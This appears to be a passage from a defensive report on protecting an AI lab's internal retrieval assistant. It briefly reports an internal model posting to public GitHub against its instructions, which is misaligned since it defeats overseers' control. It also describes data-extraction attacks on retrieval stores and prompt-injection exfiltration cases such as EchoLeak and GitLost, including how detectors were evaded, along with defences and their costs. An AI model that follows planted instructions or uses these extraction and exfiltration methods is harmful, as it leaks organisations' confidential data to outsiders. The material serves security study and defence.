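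He and colleagues tested 16 systems, pairing each of four models with two collections, emails from the energy company Enron and online medical consultations, both with and without an instruction to keep stored text private. Each store held 1,000 entries and each search returned ten, so a perfect attacker would need 100 queries to copy everything. On the medical collection with the protective instruction, the SECRET attack extracted 34.0% of the store from the Claude system in about 300 queries, and between 45.7% and 49.4% from the systems using Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Five other attacks extracted nothing from Claude or GPT-4o mini and at most 17.8% from the other two. SECRET also extracted nothing when the researchers ran it on the models without a store, so the text must have come from retrieval, not the models' memory.

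In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six existing attacks with 200 queries each on fourteen models and four collections. They measured separately how many of the retrieved chunks were new and how often the model copied something. The product of the two figures came close to the actual leakage. With Qwen-3-235B and the Enron emails, for example, one attack reached 81.2% of the chunks that 200 queries could return, and 58.5% of its queries led to copying. The product is 47.5%, close to the 46.2% that the attack extracted. An older attack on the same system reached more chunks, 87.1%, but the model copied text in only 0.5% of cases, so almost nothing leaked.

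These percentages are shares of the most that 200 queries could return, which can be a tiny part of the store. At five emails per query, the maximum is 1,000, so the highest score, 88.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, is about 880 emails from a collection of 577,401.

Attack scores also vary widely between models. The attack that scored 88.3% with Gemini 3 Flash scored 6.8% on the same emails with DeepSeek-V3. A lab that tried only this attack might have thought DeepSeek-V3 was safe, but a different attack scored 64.4% on it.

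Progress in AI doesn't obviously help the defender. Zhang and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more (correlation 0.578). They tested only a few models, none newer than late 2025, but the result makes sense because a request to copy the retrieved text is also an instruction. Better search can help the attacker too. Some systems rewrite each query before searching, to find documents that the user's own wording would miss, and in these tests this helped even clumsy attacks reach more of the store.

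Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, designed an attack to reach more documents. It collects keywords from each answer, groups them into topics and estimates each topic's share of the store. It gradually lowers the weight of topics it has already visited and picks new ones that are far apart. In 250 queries it extracted between 574 and 711 different chunks, depending on the collection and the model. On the medical consultations with Llama 2, it extracted 574, compared with 445 for the best earlier attack. These counts need some caution, because 250 queries returning three chunks each can return at most 750 chunks, but the paper reports totals of up to 1,492 before removing duplicates in the same set of tests. The reported cost and running time are easier to believe. Writing all 250 queries with a commercial model cost about two cents, and at 20 to 26 seconds per query the whole attack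 takes less than two hours.

### Questions that look ordinary

All of these attacks ask for a copy, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. An attack called IKEA instead asks ordinary questions, starting from a list of topics that the store probably covers. If an answer is informative, it asks more about that topic and related ones. If not, it tries those topics less often.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared IKEA with five other attacks. (This Qi is not the researcher who attacked the custom chatbots.) A classifier designed to detect extraction intent stopped most of the other attacks' queries but had no real effect on IKEA, because the text of IKEA's queries showed no such intent.

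However, IKEA was less efficient. Averaged over four collections, only 24.5% of the items its queries retrieved were new, compared with 60.9% for the attack that explored most widely. IKEA's share rose to 35.5% when the researchers made each question differ from the earlier ones. It also extracted hardly any exact text. On a scale from 0 to 100 for shared wording, its answers scored 0.23 on a Chinese medical collection and 1.98 on a Vietnamese one, while an attack that combined random tokens with a request to copy scored 60.71 and 100. Zhang and colleagues also tested IKEA, but they added explicit requests to copy, so its queries no longer looked like ordinary questions.

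Extraction rates that count only near-exact copies understate what a lab could lose, because a competitor doesn't need the exact wording of the failed experiment's write-up. "Low-precision runs diverge above this learning rate" is enough, and someone who may read the write-up will get that sentence by asking a single ordinary question. An employee also knows the names of the projects and which results people were excited about, so he has a much better list of topics to ask about than the IKEA attack does.

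### Testing for a document, and stealing the embeddings

A *membership test* checks whether a particular document is in the store. The attacker must already have the document or a good guess at its contents, so the test reveals less than extraction would. He et al. describe several methods. The simplest is to ask the assistant directly. The attacker can also compare the assistant's answers with the suspected text or, more stealthily, ask natural questions whose answers reveal whether the document is there. Someone who has bought a supposedly leaked research plan could use such a test to help check whether it is real.

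If the lab's permission filter works, a user can't use a membership test to learn about documents he isn't allowed to read, because those documents can't affect his answers. He doesn't need the test for documents he is allowed to read, because he can search for them directly.

The lab can use the same test to check its filter. It could take 100 restricted documents, write 100 plausible fakes, and have someone with very little access try to tell them apart by questioning the assistant. Guessing would get about half right. A score of 70% would mean that restricted text was reaching the tester, perhaps through a cache or a saved memory. This test would catch leaks that comparing access lists would miss.

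A thief who copies the embeddings can recover text from them without querying the assistant. A decoder of the kind described earlier can generate a passage, embed it, compare the result with the stolen embedding and revise the passage until the two match. The thief needs a way to compute compatible embeddings, but he can then work on his own computer for as long as he likes, where the lab's permission filters and query limits don't apply. If the invented lab's 60,000 documents have ten chunks each, and each chunk's embedding has 1,000 four-byte numbers, all the embeddings take up 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The lab should guard the embeddings as carefully as the documents.

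### What remains after the permission filter

He and colleagues assume an outsider who can query the assistant and wants to copy everything in its store. Many public chatbots are exposed in this way. The researchers cite a survey that found leaked files, including a bank's internal audit records, in 618 of 1,331 customised versions of ChatGPT. With a correct permission filter, a user can extract only what they are allowed to read. In the invented lab, even the most skilful attack from the typical researcher's account can therefore reach no more than 3,000 documents.

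What remains is copying in bulk. Suppose that each query returns five of the 3,000 documents at random. The chance that one query misses a given document is 1 − 5/3000, so after $q$ queries the expected share of documents that have come up at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{3000}\right)^{q}.$$

This is about 15% after 100 queries and 81% after 1,000. An attacker who never retrieved the same document twice would finish in 600.

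A real search returns the closest matches rather than a random sample, so an overview page that touches on many subjects may come up repeatedly, while a page of bare numbers from an old log may never match a query. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack for 6,000 queries on what appears to be a collection of 3,633 medical texts, which gives an idea of the difference this makes. The middle column below applies the same formula to a collection of that size, with five texts returned per query.

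| Queries | Expected if retrieval were random | Measured by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 47.0% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 62.7% |
| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 83.7% |

The attack needed twelve times as many queries to get from 30% to 84%. SECRET also fell well short of the 95% that the formula gives for its 300 queries on 1,000 entries, partly because the model refused or copied badly in some answers. If the invented lab's store behaved like the medical one, 1,000 queries would reach roughly half of the researcher's documents.

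Attackers can partly close this gap by adapting. When He and colleagues removed parts of SECRET to measure what each contributed, random passages alone extracted 32.5% of the store, while the full attack extracted 54.2%.

The formula also counts a document as retrieved once a query returns any part of it, so it can overstate how much text a user has copied. If every document has ten chunks and each query returns five, the researcher's store has 30,000 chunks, and 1,000 random queries would retrieve only 15% of the text. Reaching 81% would take about 10,000 queries.

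Percentages can mislead when people have different levels of access. A research director who may read all 60,000 documents would see only 8% of them in 1,000 random queries, but that is about 4,800 documents, twice as many as the researcher would get. Her searches would also return fewer repeats, so her login would be a greater risk than the researcher's if stolen.

The larger weakness of the calculation is that a sensible thief would look for the most valuable documents rather than try to copy everything. Most of the 3,000 documents are probably meeting notes, outdated plans and half-finished drafts. Twenty good questions about what failed and why would return at most 100 documents, about 3% of the total, and could easily include the most valuable ones. The lab built the assistant to find relevant passages quickly, and it would do the same for a thief. Measuring coverage won't reveal this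 kind of theft, and limits on bulk copying won't prevent it.

### Defences and what they cost researchers

The four papers tested several ways to stop a model from revealing stored text. Percentages in the table below are comparable only within a row, because He and colleagues report shares of a 1,000-entry store and Zhang and colleagues report shares of the maximum that 200 queries could return.

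| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep stored text private | SECRET against Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 36.5% to 34.0% | Not measured | He and colleagues |
| Classifier that checks each query | A known attack: 57.5% to 0.2%. The same search with a disguised request: 59.6% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
| Check that blocks answers too close to the source, added to the classifier | Disguised request: 59.6% to 26.5% | Not measured | Zhang and colleagues |
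| Rephrasing passages before the model sees them | 45.5% to 36.7% | A judge preferred the new answers 37.1% of the time | He and colleagues |
| Summarising passages before the model sees them | 45.5% to 0% | A judge preferred the new answers 19.6% of the time | He and colleagues |

The classifier works very well until the attacker changes the wording. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the request to copy as a reasoning or coding task, leakage returned to its undefended level. In tests by He and colleagues, a detector called DataSentinel caught the versions of SECRET written for two of the four models, but it also flagged 96.1% of a set of complicated but harmless prompts. Researchers at an AI lab give their assistant long, odd, technical instructions all day, which is the sort of text that such detectors misjudge.

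*Output checks* compare an answer with the retrieved passages and block it if the two are too similar. They cut the disguised attack by more than half, but He and colleagues evaded such a check completely by having the model apply a trivial encoding to its answer, which they then reversed. Honest researchers have no reason to encode their answers, so the check would block them when they need exact text. They may need a learning rate, a line from a configuration file or an error message, for which a paraphrase would be no use.

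Summarising had the largest measured effect on copying, but it also reduced answer quality the most. The judge, another language model, preferred the new answers only 19.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected if quality were unchanged. The zero in the table means only that nothing passed the test for near-exact copying. The text that SECRET obtained still scored 0.911 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is identical. Lyu and colleagues found that summarising barely reduced what their attack extracted. The results may differ because they were largely after details such as phone numbers, which, like learning rates, can survive a summary intact.

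A lab could also rewrite the whole store in advance. Qi and colleagues found this to be the most effective defence against answers that reproduce the stored content, at an estimated cost of $6,097 and more than ten days of processing for 517,000 emails. An AI company could easily afford the money, but researchers would still need the rewritten documents to describe what happened in each experiment, so a thief could still learn this from them.

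Another defence drops search results that match a query only weakly. Qi and colleagues found that a strict cutoff stopped nearly all attacks but also hid many relevant documents. But in tests by He and colleagues, SECRET extracted 24.6% of the store in its first 100 queries even with a cutoff that removed about half of the relevant documents. An employee asking questions about real projects would get strong matches, which the cutoff would let through.

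These measures make more sense for a public chatbot than for an access-controlled store. If a researcher is allowed to read a document in full, there is little point in stopping the assistant from quoting it to him. The lab's remaining concern is how much he copies out, which calls for limits on volume.

The simplest option is a *query budget*, a cap on the number of searches per person. The invented lab's 400 staff and their agents make 20,000 searches a day, or 50 per staff member, so a researcher with average use makes 1,000 legitimate queries in 20 working days. If the lab set the cap at 100 a day, a thief could make the same number in ten working days without exceeding it. The cap would stop someone from copying everything on their last afternoon, but it would also stop an honest researcher whose agent needed 300 searches to trace a fault overnight.

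The budget has to apply to a person's total use across all of his agents and sessions. If each agent has its own budget, he can start ten agents and get ten times as much. The budget also has to cover the original files, because a thief who can download a whole folder from the wiki doesn't need to extract it through an assistant five passages at a time.

A budget that counts only documents a person has never retrieved before would be better targeted, and the lab can already identify these from its log. Someone working on one project will keep returning to the same few hundred documents, while an attacker tries to avoid repeats. If the limit were 150 new documents a week, copying all 3,000 would take at least 20 weeks. But legitimate research can also exceed the limit. A person who has just joined a project, or who wants to compare every diverged run from the past two years, may need 300 unfamiliar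 documents in a day. The lab could let him go over the limit if he gives a reason, and have a colleague who knows the work review it afterwards.

*Detecting unusually broad querying* has the same difficulty, and there is little evidence on how well it works. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacks to 200 queries partly because more might trigger monitoring, but they didn't test a monitor. The ordinary-looking attack in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues mostly retrieved items it had already retrieved, so a monitor that checks for continual retrieval of new material might miss it.

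False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good detector. Suppose it wrongly flags each honest employee on 1% of working days. With 400 staff and 250 working days a year, that makes 1,000 false alarms a year. If one thief is active for ten days and the detector flags him every day, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Nobody should lose access because of one alarm, and reviewers would need to see the queries themselves, since a thief and someone writing a thorough survey of failed experiments could have similar query counts.

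## Preventing planted instructions from making an assistant leak

An assistant with a correct permission filter is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads with an employee's access rights and may write to an outsider. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, call this kind of failure a *confused deputy*, where someone without permission tricks a program with broad access into acting for them. A query budget won't prevent it, because the outsider may need only one answer.

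### A meeting on 7 May

Bhatt and colleagues describe an email attack in which an outside sender, Bob, suggests a meeting and asks an employee, Alice, to name a day. His hidden instruction tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number.

Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. It searches her mailbox using both her request and the email, and finds a message that gives the revenue as $7 million. The assistant drafts a reply that proposes 7 May, and Alice sends it.

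She reviewed the draft, but it was polite, answered Bob's visible question and contained nothing that looked confidential. She probably only checked whether she was free that day. If she had been busy and changed the date to the 9th, Bob would have believed that the revenue was $9 million. To catch the leak, she would have needed to know that the assistant had opened a message about revenue to schedule a meeting, and nothing in the draft showed this.

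A meeting time can't carry much information. If a month has 20 working days with 16 half-hour slots each, there are 320 possible times, so a proposed time carries at most $\log_2 320 \approx 8.3$ bits, or about one character of text. Bob would need thousands of emails to copy a long report. But many of a lab's most valuable facts are short. In the invented lab, "3 o'clock on the 4th" could stand for $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the learning rate at which low-precision runs diverge. Whether a secret project worked is a single bit, which an email could carry by opening with "Hi" or "Hello".

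The same attack works in a document that several people edit. Bob hides an instruction in the shared text. When Alice asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it follows Bob's instruction and adds information from files that only she can open. Bob can then read that information in the new paragraph, so nobody has to send it to him.

### Leaks in deployed assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's email, chats and files, and security researchers have repeatedly made it leak in this way. In one attack, called EchoLeak, an outsider only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at the security company Aim did it.

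The team first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. They wrote a long one, with sections under everyday headings such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that many ordinary questions would match some part of it. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, but the email got past it because the team wrote the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned an AI.

Those instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information in its input into the web address of an image. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the information out. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request and so passed the data on. The email also included an instruction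 not to cite it, so a list of sources wouldn't have alerted the employee.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's input, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. A web address can hold much more text than a meeting date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

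Ravia also writes that, as far as his team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But *EchoLeak*, another page from his company, Aim Security, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That should have kept this email out, though the assistant then couldn't help with any correspondence from outside the company.

Blocking one route for leaking data left others open. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot followed instructions in the link, using the victim's access to emails, calendar and files. Copilot disabled images in its finished answers, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relayed the data. Microsoft has patched this too.

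AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (December 2026) reported three more routes, which Ravia's team, now part of Cato Networks, had discovered. One again used an image's address. In another, Copilot ran code that sent data out, although Microsoft had said in its documentation that the code had no outside connection. In the third, Copilot saved a file containing a link. Microsoft's background software fetched the link within one to eight minutes, even if the user never opened the file, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*. Microsoft closed the last route on 15 November, about three months after the team finished reporting them. The researchers know of no real attacks.

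A lab's code is exposed in the same way. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's agents for automating work on code. An outsider could plant instructions in a bug report on an organisation's public repository and get an agent to leak code from its private ones. The agent had standing permission to read every repository, so this was also a case of the all-purpose account. The agent refused the planted request at first, but complied after the researchers added the word "Additionally".

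Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, blames a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A research assistant needs the private data, and it is hard to keep it away from every text that an outsider might have written. The obvious remaining option is to restrict the outgoing routes, but this can disable features that many researchers would want. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits outgoing connections and turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads, according to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026). The security company Check Point still found a way around the restrictions that could send a user's messages to an attacker's server. OpenAI had fixed it by 18 September 2026.

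### Web searches that give secrets away

Leaks can happen without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. An assistant can also reveal a secret just by looking something up.

Suppose the invented lab's assistant reads the write-up of the failed experiment and then searches the web for other reports of low-precision training diverging at that learning rate. The search is sensible, but the query contains the main finding. The company that runs the search engine can read the query and may compete with the lab, since Google and Microsoft both develop their own AI models.

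In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much such queries reveal. They built 1,001 research tasks from invented company documents and public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question. In one task, an agent has to find how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. The answer, 15%, is in an internal document. The agent then has to find the year in which Instagram's share of some content was also 15%.

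The agent searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth and then once for Instagram and 15%. No single query reveals that Lee's Market grew by 15%, but someone who sees all three can work it out. Gurung and colleagues gave the list of queries to another language model and asked it to answer questions about the company's documents and to make claims about them. They counted a run as a leak if any answer or claim was at least partly right.

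Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of runs. Adding a privacy warning to its instructions reduced this only to 25.5%, mostly because the model searched the web less. The same warning helped a lot with one larger model, Gemma 4 31B, and hardly at all with another, StepFun 3.5 Flash. Training had a much larger effect on Qwen3-4B than the warning did.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved completely | Runs that leaked |
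|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from its web queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The second row matters most to a lab that trains its own research agents. Rewarding the model only for solving tasks made it leak more, partly because it learned to search more, making 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8.

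The privacy training added a penalty for queries that gave something away. A classifier estimated the probability $P$ that a list of queries leaked private information. If $w$ is the latest batch of queries and $W$ is the recent history including that batch, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl\{\,0,\;\; P(w) - 0.5,\;\; P(W) - \max\bigl(P(W \setminus w),\, 0.5\bigr)\bigr\},$$

where $W \setminus w$ is the history without the latest batch. The middle term penalises a batch that leaks on its own, and the last term penalises one that completes a pattern. If the earlier queries score 0.3 and the new batch brings the total to 0.9, the penalty is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, however harmless the batch looks by itself. The trained model still made 5.1 web queries per task, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.

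The 6.5% figure depends on which model checks the queries for leaks. On a sample of 100 tasks, the usual judge found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. However, the tests assumed an observer who sees every query from a task in order. Gurung and colleagues treat this as close to a worst case, since real observers may see only some of the queries, or see them mixed with other people's. They also trained only small models and wrote the tasks so that web searches would depend on private facts.

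A lab can avoid much of the problem by keeping its own copy of public papers and software documentation, so that most searches stay within its network. The copy will lack the newest work, which researchers often want most, so some queries will still have to go outside.

### Checking everyone involved

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that stops the meeting-date leak without having to recognise it. A document may enter the model's input only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. If $A$ is the set of people involved and $R(d)$ is again the set of people who may read document $d$, the condition is

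$$A \subseteq R(d).$$

Bob isn't allowed to read the message about revenue, so the assistant leaves it out of the model's input, and the model can't encode a number it never received. If Bob copies in Charlie, the assistant has to check Charlie's permissions too.

As an exception, the assistant may use a restricted document in a draft that a person will review, if Alice explicitly agrees. Asking her protects her better than having her read the draft, because a request to use "Project X revenue" in a reply about scheduling looks odd, while "7 May" in the draft doesn't. But if she gets such requests with every email, she will soon approve them without reading. An assistant that sends emails by itself has to leave the document out.

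How much less useful the rule makes the assistant depends on what people are writing. In the invented lab, an engineer might want to send a memo about the diverged run to seven colleagues. If each colleague independently has an 80% chance of being allowed to read any given document that she can read, all seven can read only $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of her documents. Labs usually give access to whole project teams, so the real share within one project would be much higher. But this memo also needs the older write-up from another project, and only four people can read both that and the run's log, so the assistant can't explain the divergence in the memo. The engineer can ask the write-up's owner to give her colleagues access, or find the cause in a private session and decide for herself what to tell them.

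*A shared paper draft* is harder. Suppose three of the lab's researchers are writing a paper with two university colleagues. Everyone who can read the draft counts as involved, so the assistant may use only public documents and whatever the lab has shared with the university. It can't fetch an unpublished result for the paper until someone clears that result for the outside authors. This restriction is reasonable because the paper will be published anyway and someone should make that decision. If an author later wants to add a sixth person, the lab has to check the sources again before sharing the draft, because the assistant chose them for the original five. And if anyone in the lab with the link can open the draft, all 400 staff have to count as involved.

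With *an email to an outsider*, the rule excludes every internal document, including Alice's calendar. The assistant therefore can't suggest a day, which is all Bob openly asked for. The lab could make an exception that shows the model when she is free but not what her appointments are. A date in the reply would then reveal little more than her availability.

Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule on principle, so a lab would have to estimate from its own records how much the rule would worsen drafts. It could take a month of drafts, look up who received each one, and count how many of the documents the assistant used were closed to at least one recipient. People could then look at a sample to see which drafts would have been worse without those documents.

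The rule also needs to define precisely who is involved. In the EchoLeak attack, an employee was asking Copilot a question in private. If only the person asking and the intended recipients count, the employee was the only person involved, and the rule would have allowed everything. To stop the attack, the rule must also count whoever wrote the text in the model's input. The assistant would then have to handle an outsider's email and a restricted document in separate sessions. Applying this to authors inside the lab would severely limit the assistant, because the author of a useful old wiki page may not be allowed to read most of what the assistant needs today. A lab would probably count only outside authors and accept some risk from its own staff.

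A search engine is also a recipient, so under the strict version of the rule, an assistant would have to finish its web searches before it opened any restricted document. Its queries then couldn't reveal what the documents contain, but it also couldn't look up anything it had learned from them.

Even a strict version has gaps. It depends on the ACLs being correct, and it doesn't stop people from copying documents they are allowed to read. It also covers only what enters the input, so a model that has learned secrets in training needs a matching rule about who may use it.

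### Detectors and fixed plans

Most existing defences try to recognise an attack. Some detectors look for planted instructions in the input, and a related method, *spotlighting*, marks which parts of the input come from the user and which come from outside. Bhatt and colleagues object that an honest request and a malicious one can be identical. Alice might receive the same email asking for Project X's revenue from Bob and from her manager, but only her manager is entitled to know it.

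An attacker can also keep trying. If a detector catches 95% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 emails gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Ravia adds that detectors are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are scarce. Detectors are still worth having as a second layer, since they may catch an attack on a document that someone has left open by mistake.

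Output filters look for sensitive text before it reaches the recipient. They could catch "$7 million" in a reply to Bob, but would let "7 May" through.

Another approach is to fix the assistant's actions in advance. CaMeL, a 2025 design that Bhatt and colleagues discuss, derives a sequence of steps from the user's request and freezes it, so nothing the assistant reads later can add a step. If Alice asks for a summary of her emails, a planted instruction to forward them to Bob has no effect because forwarding wasn't in the plan. But fixing the steps wouldn't stop the attack in the meeting-date example, where the plan was to search the mailbox and draft a reply, and Bob changed only what the assistant searched for and wrote.

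CaMeL also enforces policies on which data may go where, and Bhatt and colleagues say that coded messages can get around these too. This objection is strong against a policy that checks a message's wording, but weaker against a system that records which documents the model has read and applies their permissions to whatever it writes. Such a system would block the reply to Bob, whatever date it proposed, because the model had read the revenue message. It would enforce much the same rule as Bhatt and colleagues do, but when text leaves the model instead of when it enters.

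Fixed plans have a drawback for research. An agent tracing a fault often can't choose its third search until it has read the results of the second. The plan would have to leave such searches unspecified, and a planted instruction could influence them.

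## Measuring how well each route conveys facts, and at what cost

A model that had learned the lab's documents would need fewer searches, so there would be fewer for a planted instruction to steer. But this only helps if the model can answer questions about what it learned. Early tests suggested that it mostly couldn't, but newer tests show that it can, at least for small collections, if the lab rewrites the documents hundreds of times before training.

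### A test with four conditions

A lab can measure how well each route conveys facts by writing questions about a set of its own documents and having the same model answer them with neither retrieval nor fine-tuning, with retrieval alone, with fine-tuning alone, and with both. The run with neither shows which questions the model could already answer. Comparing the run with both to the run with retrieval alone shows whether fine-tuning still adds anything when the right passage is in the input.

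The test should give both routes the same documents. In the invented lab, a model trained on all 60,000 documents might well beat a search limited to the 3,000 that a typical researcher is allowed to read, but that result would measure the effect of the permission filter.

The questions also need filtering, because neither route can help with a question the model can already answer. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that retrieval did not significantly improve accuracy on several benchmarks, and suggests that this was because models often knew the answers already. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, a test of commercial fine-tuning services, put their news questions to GPT-4o beforehand and dropped the ones it got right. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, kept only tasks that a model solved five times out of five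 when it had the necessary fact in its input. A lab that applies both checks is left with questions that the model can answer only when it has the document.

A question for a closed-book model also has to name what it is about. "Why did the run diverge?" is clear next to the run's log, but without the log it could refer to any run in the lab's history.

The number of questions also limits how small a difference a test can detect. If a model gets 65% right on $n$ questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that score) is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / n}$. This comes to 6.7 percentage points for 50 questions, 2.4 for 400 and 0.7 for 4,609. Many of the differences between the two routes are between one and four points, so a 50-question test will not detect them.

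### The early result in favour of retrieval

Ovadia and colleagues ran all four conditions on three open models with about 7 billion weights each ("7B"). They tested new knowledge with 910 multiple-choice questions about American news from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Their basic retrieval setup used one embedding model and at most five chunks per question. They also tried fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each chunk. The table shows results for two of the three models.

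| Condition | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.1% | 35.3% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning on the articles | 81.0% | 32.6% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% |

Fine-tuning on the articles barely helped Mistral and left Llama 2 scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. Both models did worse with fine-tuning and retrieval combined than with retrieval alone, perhaps because the training had damaged their ability to use the retrieved text.

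The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single chunk, so the search only had to find one passage to get the whole answer. Mistral also scored 48.1% without any documents, which shows how much a model can get right by educated guessing. But the gap of nearly 30 points between retrieval and the best fine-tuned version is too large for the questions alone to explain.

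There was one hint of what would come later. Accuracy rose with every paraphrase that Ovadia and colleagues added, for all three models.

### Why training on the documents themselves teaches so little

If the write-up of the failed experiment says that a run at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ diverged, continued pretraining makes "diverged" more likely after those particular words. But a researcher will probably ask which learning rates to avoid. Models that have learned "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. This is a bigger problem for an experiment with a single write-up than for famous facts, which the web states in thousands of ways.

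Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2024, on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model correctly answered 11% of exam questions about them.

To find out why, they trained nearly 700 more models on invented facts, varying the form of the training text while keeping the amount of text per fact roughly constant. Articles were among the worst forms and question-and-answer pairs among the best. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs were even better at filling a gap in an encyclopaedia article than models trained on such articles.

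Two other findings are discouraging for a lab. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, and the models usually got the order of magnitude right but the number wrong. In one example, a model gave 912 donors instead of 578. An error of that size in a learning rate could make a training run diverge. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. A lab's documents contain far more than 4,000 facts, many of them numbers.

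### Rewriting the documents

If a model learns a fact from seeing it in many forms, a lab can have another model write those forms. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes one such method, EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document, then writes new texts, each about how two or three of these entities relate to each other in the document. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method doesn't run out of things to write about as quickly as paraphrasing does.

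Yang explains the benefit with a simplified model of learning. Suppose a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another. A model that only memorises will learn these two links and not the one from A to C, but a synthetic text about A and C states it outright. After $t$ rounds of such writing, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right).$$

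Here $p$ is the share that the documents state directly, and $C$ is the share that someone could work out by following chains of stated links. The remaining terms describe how fast the model picks these up. A fraction $\mu(k)$ of them has the chance $a_k$ of turning up in each round. The result climbs quickly at first, then slows and levels off at $p + C$, because rewriting can't teach a link that the documents don't support.

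For the diverged run, the model would have to connect the learning rate in the log with the warning in the older write-up. EntiGraph rewrites one document at a time, so none of its texts would make that connection. Yang gives only one example, admittedly artificial, of a trained model comparing two articles that no synthetic text had discussed together. The lab could have a model write about both documents at once, but the resulting text would need the same stricter permissions as a summary of both.

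Yang tested the method on QuALITY, a set of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and stories. GPT-4 expanded the documents from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Training on the expanded text raised the closed-book accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the original documents lowered the model's accuracy, and training on paraphrases raised it only slowly.

Retrieval raised the same model's score to 60.35%, a gain of 20.86 points. EntiGraph's gain of 16.73 points was just over 80% as large. The retrieval system was much better than the one from 2023. It used a commercial embedding model and a *reranker*, a second model that rescores the search results. For 99.63% of questions, the eight chunks it chose included one from the right article, though that chunk did not necessarily contain the answer. Retrieval and EntiGraph together reached 62.60%, so fine-tuning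 no longer made retrieval worse and instead added about two points.

GPT-4 was far more capable than the model in training, so the gains might have come more from GPT-4's abilities than from the documents. Yang repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of GPT-4 to generate the text. As the amount of text grew, scores rose at the same rate as with GPT-4, though they were lower. This helps a lab that does not want to send its internal documents to another company's model for rewriting.

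The rewriting also introduces errors. In a sample of 150 synthetic sentences, about half were opinions, and the article supported 94.4% of the rest. Yang expects more errors with difficult material such as research papers, which is what a lab has. In the only test on technical material, which used 15 lecture transcripts from courses on subjects like machine learning, accuracy rose from 48.26% to 53.87%, a third of the gain on QuALITY.

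### Fine-tuning that beats retrieval

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, first tried four existing methods, including EntiGraph, on the same 265 documents, with up to 700 million synthetic tokens each. The performance of all four levelled off below that of retrieval. Three of the methods generate documents and one generates questions with answers. Mixing different kinds of documents made little difference, but mixing documents with questions and answers made a large one.

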